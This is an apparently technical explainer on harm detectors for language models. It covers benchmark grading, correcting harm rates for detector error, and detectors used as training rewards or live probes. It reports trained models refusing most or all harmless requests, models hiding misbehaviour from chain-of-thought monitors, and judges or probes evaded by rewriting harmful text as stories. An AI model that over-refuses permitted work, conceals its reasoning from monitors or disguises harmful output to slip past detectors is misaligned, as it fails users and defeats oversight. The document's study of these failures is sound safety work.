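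H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to each label. Entropy is about 0.69 when a model gives "safe" and "unsafe" equal chances, and 0.06 when it is 99% sure of one of them. A cautious tester could, for example, count a "safe" verdict with high entropy as a violation.

MLCommons doesn't disclose which models are in the ensemble or how it combines them. If it did, a company could put the same ensemble in front of its own product and block exactly the answers the test would flag, so the product would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. A similar problem arises when a developer trains a model against the detector that later tests it.

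### From a harm rate to a grade

MLCommons converts the harm rate into one of five grades. Four of them depend on a comparison with a reference score. To set that score, MLCommons takes the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
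| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024, none of which was Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Very Good, GPT-4o was Good, and OLMo, an older open model included as a control, was Poor. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when a moderation filter checked their output, so a grade applies to the whole system, including its safeguards. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 as its safety benchmark, with public grades for English and French, alongside version 0.5 of a draft jailbreak benchmark.

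Most of the scale is relative, so a model can be graded "Good" even when a very high share of its answers is flagged as harmful. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a results page from a Chinese-language trial, lists the Good band for violent crimes as 22.8% to 68.4% of answers flagged, which implies a reference score of 45.6%. MLCommons' page for another run lists the same band as 10.9% to 32.6%, which implies a reference score of about 21.7%. A buyer who sees only the grade cannot tell which range applies.

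Another flaw in the category grades, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, is that MLCommons counts each violation under the category of the prompt. If a defamation prompt leads a model to explain how to commit fraud, the answer counts as a defamation violation.

### How the detector's mistakes change the score

Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a score: the choice of prompts, the randomness of the model's answers, and the detector's errors. They think the detector's errors are currently the largest source.

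Suppose a share p of a model's answers is truly harmful. The detector has recall r, which statisticians also call sensitivity, and false positive rate f. It flags r × p of all answers correctly and f × (1 − p) wrongly, so the observed harm rate is

q = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives p = (q − f) / (r − f). The formula is more often written with specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate:

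true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 5% of answers, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%. For 10,000 answers, about 193 of the 500 flags are false.

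If the same detector flags 2% of answers, the estimate is zero, because it would mistakenly flag that many answers from a completely safe model. A flag rate below 2% gives a negative estimate, which evaluators usually take to mean that the true rate is too low for this detector to measure.

As in live traffic, false positives distort the count far more than misses do when harm is rare. MLCommons still designed its ensemble to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high false positive rate, a tradeoff that suits a guardrail better than a test that measures risk.

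Ghosh and colleagues reply that the reference system's score has the same bias, so the effect on the grades is much smaller. This is only partly true, because misses cancel out when one score is divided by the other, but false positives add roughly the same amount to both and pull the ratio towards 1. If 4% of the reference system's answers are harmful and 1% of another system's are, the example detector flags 5.5% and 2.9%. The second system gives harmful answers at a quarter of the reference's rate, which should earn it a Very Good, but the observed ratio is 0.52, so it gets a Good.

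The Excellent grade uses a fixed limit rather than a comparison with a reference score, so the detector's errors don't cancel out. A detector that wrongly flags even 1 harmless answer in 500 would put a flawless system at 0.2%, above the limit. If the false positive rate is high, a system that does more than refuse probably can't earn an Excellent, since flat refusals are the easiest answers to recognise as safe. In the later jailbreak test, MLCommons again gave none of 39 systems an Excellent for safety.

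For that test, MLCommons reports that the detector has a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are, as is usual, the share of harmful answers marked safe and the share of harmless answers marked unsafe, the detector would mark 29.7% of a perfectly safe model's answers as harmful. The errors also shrink the difference between two scores, because each extra percentage point in the true rate of harmful answers raises the observed rate by only 0.532 points (0.829 − 0.297). MLCommons reports that jailbreaks lowered safety scores by 19.81% on average. If that means percentage points, and the error rates were the same with and without an attack, the true drop was about 37 points. The second assumption is doubtful, since an attack changes how the answers look. MLCommons says that these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

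### Measuring the errors with a human-labelled sample

To use the correction, a developer needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which requires people to label some of the answers. It's better to sample flagged and unflagged answers separately, because most labels in a plain random sample would go to harmless answers. If 3.4% of answers are harmful, 1,250 random answers contain only about 43 harmful ones.

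Suppose the detector flags 500 of 10,000 answers. People label 250 of the flagged ones and find 153 harmful. They also label 1,000 of the unflagged ones and find 4 harmful.

- Harmful and flagged: 153 / 250 × 500 = 306 answers.
- Harmful and missed: 4 / 1,000 × 9,500 = 38 answers.
- Sensitivity: 306 / (306 + 38) ≈ 0.89.
- Specificity: the other 194 flags are false, and 9,656 answers are harmless, so 1 − 194 / 9,656 ≈ 0.98.

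The sample also gives the true rate directly, since 306 + 38 = 344 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, or 3.4%. The formula becomes useful when the developer runs the model again, perhaps on new prompts that provoke the same kinds of answer, and doesn't want to pay for new labels.

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If 5% of answers are flagged, the estimate is 3.4% at a specificity of 0.98, 2.3% at 0.97 and 4.5% at 0.99. Both changes from 3.4% are larger than the sampling error from a few thousand prompts, so a developer with money left for testing would often do better to buy more labels than more prompts.

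### A change of style can look like a change in safety

It is risky for a developer to skip the labelling and rely on the error rates that a judge's makers have published, as Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) show in *Know Thy Judge*. They gave four open judges 100 answers from an existing dataset, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful. Then they had a language model rewrite the answers as bullet points, as news reports and as stories, without changing the content. People who labelled the rewritten answers gave almost exactly the same labels as before. The judges' error rates for the original answers and the stories were as follows.

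| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, story | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Bullet points made little difference. News style doubled the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed, to 24%, but barely affected the other three judges. The test used only 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, so one answer accounts for 2 percentage points and the small differences are not meaningful. The jump from 12% to 36% represents 12 answers and is hard to attribute to chance. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe by adding harmless text.

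These figures can be applied to two hypothetical models that each give harmful answers to 20% of the prompts, where one writes plainly and the other tells stories. HarmBench's judge would flag 35% of the first model's answers (0.88 × 20% + 0.22 × 80%) and 24% of the second's (0.64 × 20% + 0.14 × 80%). The second model would look much safer, even though both give harmful answers equally often. If the developer then corrected the second model's score with the error rates from plain answers, the estimate would be (0.24 − 0.22) / (0.88 − 0.22), or 3%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 24%.

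For this reason, the human-labelled sample has to come from the model under test, and a new version of a model needs a new sample. Fine-tuning often changes a model's tone and the length of its answers, which may change the judge's error rates.

### Judges that keep to their own idea of harm

Judges also have trouble following a definition of harm that differs from their own. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 general models and specialised safety judges changed their verdicts when given new information in the prompt or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as harmful.

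A benchmark with unusual rules needs a judge model that applies them. A judge that classifies all medical advice without a disclaimer as dangerous may apply AILuminate's disclaimer rule easily, but one that checks for false medical claims may keep flagging wrong advice that the standard allows.

Fine-tuning a detector seems to help more than giving it instructions. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human labels on 65.1% of about 1,800 answers. Adding a description of the safety policy to the prompt did not change that figure. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 labelled answers, together with rules for the disputed cases. On their own test set, the model matched 89.3% of the human labels, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4. Its lead was smaller on three other datasets, between 2 and 7 points. The GPT-4 version dates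 from June 2023, so the gap may be different for current models, but the result supports MLCommons' decision to fine-tune part of its ensemble.

Some of the disagreement between the judge and the human labels comes from answers that people could reasonably label either way. Zhang and colleagues read 50 cases where GPT-4 and the human label differed and found 42% of them controversial. In one typical case, a user states a prejudice and the model changes the subject without objecting, which is safe by a loose standard and unsafe by a strict one. The three people who labelled each answer in their test set agreed only about 78% of the time. A corrected harm rate is therefore the rate these labellers would have found under these instructions, and another team could reasonably arrive at a different one.

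### What one benchmark run costs

During a test, a developer can use a detector that would need far too much compute to filter pretraining data, because 12,000 answers are very few compared with a training corpus and nobody is waiting for a reply. Suppose each prompt and answer together have 500 tokens, for a total of 6 million. By the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token, a 30-million-parameter classifier needs 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to read them. A 70-billion-parameter judge needs 8.4 × 10¹⁷, about 2,300 times as many.

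The difference in hours and money is less dramatic. IBM measured 9.4 milliseconds per verdict for its hate detector. At that speed, the classifier would finish in about two minutes on a four-core CPU, or longer if the answers are long. If the judge needs two seconds of GPU time per answer, the run takes 6.7 GPU-hours, which costs $20 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Grading every answer five times would cost $100 and take about four hours on eight GPUs.

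Repeated grading averages out random variation in a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time, such as failing to flag harmful stories. Eiras and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness, and still found large shifts in their results.

To compare two versions of a model, the developer has to use the same prompts, judge, judge instructions and threshold for both. It should also store the old answers so that, if it later switches to a better judge, it can regrade them for another $20. Comparing the old judge's verdicts with the new judge's would mix up the change of judge with the change of model. MLCommons has similar rules for companies that advertise an AILuminate grade. They must state the benchmark's version and mark results from retired versions as obsolete, and the product must have the same weights,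 system prompt and safety features as the tested system.

Human labeling takes the most time. At a minute per answer, having three people label every answer would take 600 person-hours for the whole run, and over 60 for a sample of 1,250. By comparison, using a small classifier instead of the judge saves little in a single test before release. The saving matters more if the developer wants a score for every intermediate version during training. Scoring a hundred versions would take 670 GPU-hours with the judge and a little over three hours on one ordinary processor with the classifier.

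## What happens when a detector supplies the training signal?

When a model gives too many harmful answers in testing, the developer has to train it further, and the detector that counted those answers can help in three ways.

- Choosing examples: the developer runs the detector over possible fine-tuning examples and drops the flagged ones, much as it would filter pretraining data.
- Ranking answers: the model writes several answers to one prompt and the detector puts them in order. The developer trains the model to prefer the higher ones, or uses the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a rater would like better.
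- Giving a reward: the detector's score for each new answer serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

A detector's mistakes matter most in reinforcement learning. A filter on a fixed set of examples can only let through bad examples that were already there, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new answers and can produce kinds of answers that the detector misjudges. If those answers get a high score, the model will write more of them.

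### Helpfulness minus harm

A simple reward combines two scores:

reward = helpfulness − λ × harm score.

The harm score comes from the detector, and the weight λ sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up to avoid harm.

Suppose one user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and another asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The word "kill" makes the detector slightly more likely to flag a request. The scores below are invented.

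| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm score | Reward, λ = 2 | Reward, λ = 10 | Reward, λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in: full instructions | 8 | 0.90 | 6.2 | −1.0 | −46.0 |
| Break-in: how to contact the neighbour or the police | 3 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Python: the correct command | 9 | 0.20 | 8.6 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Flat refusal of either question | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

At λ = 2, the model learns to help the burglar. At λ = 10, it offers the burglar a harmless alternative and answers the programmer. At λ = 60, it refuses both.

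In this example, any weight between about 6 and 42 gives the right behaviour for both users. The upper limit comes from the detector's mistake about the Python answer. If the detector scored that answer 0.01, the same as a refusal, no weight could make the model refuse the programmer. A more accurate detector therefore allows a wider range of weights.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is an early detailed account of this kind of reward. The researchers wanted to rely less on human ratings, which are slow to collect and go out of date when the safety policy changes. Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one experiment, some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

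The method splits the policy into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user". A language model grades each statement, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ. The total reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

The helpfulness-minus-harm formula is the special case with one statement, "contains harmful content", and a weight of −λ. With more statements, the developer can reward a polite refusal more than a preachy one.

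Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts they generated four answers of known quality, for example a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and a harmful answer. They then looked for weights that put the answers in the right order. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, the penalty was

max(0, 1 + reward(b) − reward(a)),

which is zero only if the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The developer can also check the ranking on unseen examples before spending anything on reinforcement learning.

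This project used a detector in all three ways. The grader helped filter the generated answers, and the best of them became fine-tuning examples. The team ranked the answers by the rules to set the weights, and used the weighted sum as the reward. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

The team compared the resulting model with one trained only to be helpful and one that also learned from human safety ratings. People who didn't know which model had written each answer judged them as follows.

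| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human ratings produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. Rule-based rewards removed more than half of the disallowed answers while increasing needless refusals by about one percentage point. The test had only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal, so the safety figures are less precise than their decimal places imply.

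An earlier model trained on the human ratings had done much worse. It got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the team's evaluation. The ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals for the model to learn that refusing a harmless request was wrong.

Larger graders were much more accurate. The largest judged 94% of the statements correctly, the next largest 75%, and the smallest 44%, which is worse than chance. When each grader was used to train a mid-sized model, safety stayed about the same, but the larger graders produced fewer needless refusals. A weak detector in the reward may therefore cause damage that a safety test won't detect.

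### A guard model as the reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a simpler set-up with a more extreme result. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and detects whether an answer is a refusal. The team used the 4-billion-parameter version to train Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size that can answer directly or write out its thinking first.

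The training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Some were disguised as fiction or hypotheticals. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt. The team dropped prompts where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, because equal scores give the model nothing to learn from. This left 13,700 examples with thinking and 6,700 without.

The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the thinking and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward also used a second model that scores helpfulness:

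- if the thinking or the answer was unsafe, the reward was the helpfulness score or −10, whichever was lower;
- if the answer was a refusal, it was the helpfulness score or −5, whichever was lower;
- otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

The hybrid reward caps any answer that the guard flags as unsafe at −10, however helpful it is, instead of subtracting a weighted score. With the helpfulness scores from the break-in example, full instructions would earn −10, a refusal −5, and the harmless alternative 3. The model therefore does best by offering a safe alternative, and it does better by refusing than by giving harmful help.

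Two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, judged the trained models' answers. Arena-Hard, in the table, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to difficult everyday requests, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refused | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 41.7% |
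| Direct, guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% | 42.0% |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 40.8% |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 55.9% |
| Thinking, guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% | 53.1% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 51.2% |

With the guard-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Some of these refusals were appropriate, since the test had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%. The training prompts were all harmful, so refusing always earned the full reward.

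The hybrid reward fixed this. About nine in ten prompts were harmful, but the model refused only about one in twenty, so it was mostly finding safe ways to respond. For example, one prompt asked for a way to make a grandmother's fall look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invented a plot with a rigged staircase, while the retrained one gave advice on the character's motives, misleading clues and consequences without describing a method.

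The improvement had drawbacks. In thinking mode, the hybrid model lost 4.7 points on GPQA and about 2 on a mathematics test. It was also less safe than the guard-only model, especially when Qwen3-235B was the judge, which still classified 13.5% of the hybrid model's direct answers as unsafe.

### When the model learns what the detector misses

Over-optimisation is a less visible failure than refusing everything. Training keeps improving the detector's score, but the harm the detector was supposed to measure stops falling or never falls.

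Training a model against a detector could lower the measured harm without lowering the real harm. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of harmful answers in their original form and 36% of them when they were retold as stories. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful, all in plain prose. Ignoring false alarms, the judge flags 17.6% of the model's answers. If the judge supplies the reward, harmful stories get a higher reward on average than harmful prose, so training may push the model towards stories. If the model ends up giving equally harmful answers as stories, the judge flags 12.8%, a drop of more than a quarter with no change in the real harm.

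When the detector misses a harmful answer, the answer keeps its full helpfulness score and training reinforces it. Longer training gives the model more chances to find such answers. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having any notion of deceiving the detector.

Both judges in the Qwen experiment rated the model much safer after training with the hybrid reward. In direct mode, the unsafe share fell from 35.3% to 1.9% according to WildGuard, and from 52.5% to 13.5% according to Qwen3-235B. But Qwen3-235B found 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard before training, and 7 times as many afterwards. The remaining answers may be of a kind that guard models tend to miss. Qwen3-235B may also have a stricter standard. The hybrid formula penalises "unsafe" answers, whereas the guard-only reward also gave nothing for "controversial" ones, so the hybrid model may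 have learned to write answers near the border.

Mu and colleagues ran a similar check with real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. They used three detectors to estimate the share of unsafe answers.

| Training | Grader used for the rewards | OpenAI-style moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 30.7% | 26.3% | 14.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
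| Rule-based rewards | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

The improvement was largest as measured by the grader that supplied the rewards, which over-optimisation would predict. But the model trained on human ratings shows the same pattern even though its reward did not come from the grader, so differences between the detectors' standards could explain most of the gap. All three detectors put the final model between 4% and 5%, so there is little sign of serious over-optimisation.

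### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Over-optimisation is a particular worry when the detector reads a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may contain things the model learned in training to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A monitor can look for them there. If the developer also uses the monitor's verdict as a reward, the model can earn a better score by dropping either the bad intention or just the sentence that mentions it.

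Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in March 2025 that a model trained on a detector's signal can keep misbehaving without revealing it in its reasoning, so the detector no longer catches the misbehaviour.

OpenAI responded with a policy of not grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but the policy proved hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated check found graders reading the reasoning in some training runs for released models. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read these models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside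 reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

Both results can be true, since a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning may do little damage while sustained pressure does a lot. OpenAI still expects enough of this pressure to make monitoring worse. Reinforcement learning that leaves the reasoning ungraded seems much less harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to make monitoring meaningfully harder.

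OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the documentation the company thinks should be required before a large training run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring during training, with alerts that call a member of staff and pause the run. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it measures how well monitors can read a model both during training and before deployment.

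Under these guidelines, a monitor can stop a training run without lowering the model's reward. This removes the direct pressure to hide bad intentions, but some indirect pressure may remain. If staff keep adjusting and restarting the training until the alarms stop, they could end up choosing a model that doesn't set off the monitor instead of one that behaves well.

Both rewards in the Qwen experiment depended on the guard's verdict on the thinking text, a practice OpenAI tries to avoid. There is a case for this if users can see the thinking, because harmful instructions are just as harmful there as in the answer. But the Qwen team didn't report measuring whether the thinking still reliably indicated what the model would do. A developer who wants to keep the thinking reliable and protect users from harmful content in it could grade only the visible answer during training and use a live guardrail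 to hide harmful thinking.

### Why developers train on detectors anyway

Human ratings don't avoid these problems. In the OpenAI experiments, they led to far more needless refusals than the rule-based rewards did. Developers also usually turn the ratings into a reward model, which is another imperfect program that the model can learn to exploit during training. If the safety policy changes, a developer can rewrite a grader's instructions much faster than it can collect new ratings.

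Training also changes the model itself, so the safer behaviour comes with the weights and adds no delay, although further fine-tuning may weaken it. A guardrail has to check every exchange, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. By every measure in both experiments, the trained models gave far fewer harmful answers than the models they started from, so over-optimisation is more a reason to test carefully than to avoid this kind of training.

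The usual remedy is to keep a separate detector for testing. It should be trained on different data from the detector that supplies the reward, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things. The developer also shouldn't use it to choose between training runs, because picking the best of fifty runs by the test detector's score starts to optimise against that detector too.

Neither team had a fully independent test. Mu and colleagues reused the grader's statements for their internal evaluation. They acknowledge that this could repeat the grader's errors, so they added outside detectors and human judges. The Qwen team avoided Qwen3Guard for testing, but one of its two judges was a newer version of a model that had helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. Having people label a sample of the trained model's answers is a better check. It also shows how much of the remaining harm the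 original detector can catch, which matters if the developer wants to use that detector as a guardrail too.

### Scoring a million answers

In reinforcement learning, the model can't learn from an answer until the detector has scored it, so a slow detector can leave many expensive GPUs idle.

Suppose a training run produces one million answers of 4,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. By the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token:

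- a 30-million-parameter detector needs 2 × 30 million × 4 billion = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations;
- a 20-billion-parameter detector needs 2 × 20 billion × 4 billion = 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the small detector would need 10 minutes on one GPU and the large one 111 hours. The small detector would probably take longer than that. At the 3.9 milliseconds per verdict that IBM measured, it would need nearly 9 hours if each answer were split into eight pieces. Scoring many pieces at once would shorten that time.

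Suppose the model in training has 30 billion parameters. Generating the answers takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training on them takes 6, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁰ operations. The large detector adds 17% to that total, and the small one adds 0.025%.

How long the GPUs sit idle depends on how the developer divides them up. If 96 of 100 GPUs handle writing and learning while 4 run the large detector, writing and learning take about 7 hours but scoring takes 28, so the 96 GPUs sit idle for at least three-quarters of the run. With about 14 GPUs for scoring, both jobs would finish at the same time. The small detector could keep up on 4 GPUs even at IBM's slower speed. The large detector may need fewer than 14, because writing an answer one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than reading the whole answer at once. These estimates assume that the detector can score finished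 answers while the model is still writing others. If training stops after every batch to wait for scores, some GPUs will inevitably sit idle.

Rule-based rewards can take more compute, because the grader has to evaluate 13 to 18 statements about each answer. If it processed the answer again for each statement, a 20-billion-parameter grader would need 1,400 to 2,000 GPU-hours. The developer can avoid most of this by putting the question about each statement after the answer and storing the computation for the part that stays the same.

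The small detector takes little enough computation to use in any training run, but it may be inaccurate on 4,000-token answers, since IBM's small detectors did badly on long ones. The Qwen team used a guard as large as the model it was training. By the same rules, this larger guard adds about 25% to the computation for writing answers and learning from them, not counting the model that scores helpfulness.

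## Which detectors can guard a live conversation?

A guardrail has to check every exchange for as long as the service runs, so whether an operator can afford it depends largely on how much compute it uses per token. For a service whose main model has 30 billion parameters, the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token gives the following figures.

| Detector | Operations per token | Share of the main model's computation |
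|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on 46 layers | 0.38 million | 0.0006% |
| Small classifier, 38 million parameters | 76 million | 0.13% |
| Guard model, 0.8 billion parameters | 1.6 billion | 2.7% |
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 27% |

A reasoning guard reads a written policy and generates reasoning before it answers. It uses as much compute per token as any other language model of its size, but it has to process many more tokens.

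*Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of IBM guard models, suggests a 38-million-parameter variant for services with strict limits on cost and delay. A probe needs far less computation than even this small classifier.

### A probe reuses the main model's work

While a language model reads a prompt or writes an answer, it computes thousands of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. For the token at position t, *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the formula

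pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum in brackets is the logit, z. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. The developer finds W and b by training on labelled exchanges.

A harmless token sometimes produces a high logit by accident. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over the latest M tokens:

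average at t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₍ₘ₋₁₎) / M, with M = 16.

If 15 of the 16 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 20, the average is about −1.6, so the single high token doesn't cause a flag. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the program then has to store only one number between tokens.

Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange, but a live probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, because the same text comes with both labels.

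Anthropic avoids this by weighting the penalty at each position by e raised to the power of the average logit. A position with an average of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4. The probe can then score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the harm appears. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm dominates the penalty. This weighting suits a live service, where a single flag is enough to block the rest of an answer.

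The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model already computes. With 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe adds about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many, because it must process the text from scratch.

Anthropic tested its probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer. This probe nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and did better than a classifier about a third of that size. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe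 also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

### Why long prompts defeat a simple probe

Anthropic cut the exchanges in that test to at most 20,000 tokens, but Google's Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and then tested them on prompts that included whole code repositories.

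Their simplest probe averages the logits over the entire prompt:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n.

Averaging the logits across all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens with a logit of 5 each, and every other token has a logit of −1. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same request, the average is about −0.999.

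An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but that may not be enough. Even if each harmful token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 899,900 harmless tokens would together have nine times the weight of the harmful ones, and the weighted average would be about −0.4.

The maximum logit is still 5 however long the prompt is, but a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. One of the DeepMind probes, which adds up 20 separate maximums, caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

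The probe the team selected combines the two methods. It takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, and using the highest average lets a short harmful passage still stand out in a long prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
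|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

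Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The team also tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 designs, it also arrived at probes that take maximums. The differences between the best designs were too small to show which was best.

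DeepMind's running average in the table resembles Anthropic's, but its 13.6% false positive rate may not apply to Anthropic's probe. The newest token supplies half of DeepMind's average, so one or two odd tokens can raise an alarm. DeepMind also trained its probe on a single layer with a plain average over the whole prompt, whereas Anthropic trained on all layers with the 16-token window.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of the requests that another model had rewritten to make them harder to detect, while Gemini missed 21%.

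The probe's false positive rate is also too high for it to block prompts by itself. At 0.7%, the example service would wrongly refuse about 70,000 of its 10 million daily exchanges. The true number might be lower, because the ordinary short prompts in this test were all about coding, which is close to the subject of the attacks. Even so, such a probe is better suited to choosing which prompts a stronger detector should check.

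### How a guard model produces its verdict

A guard model reads text, so an operator can add one to a service without access to the main model's activations. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard (2023) established the usual design, in which the guard checks text against a list of risks.

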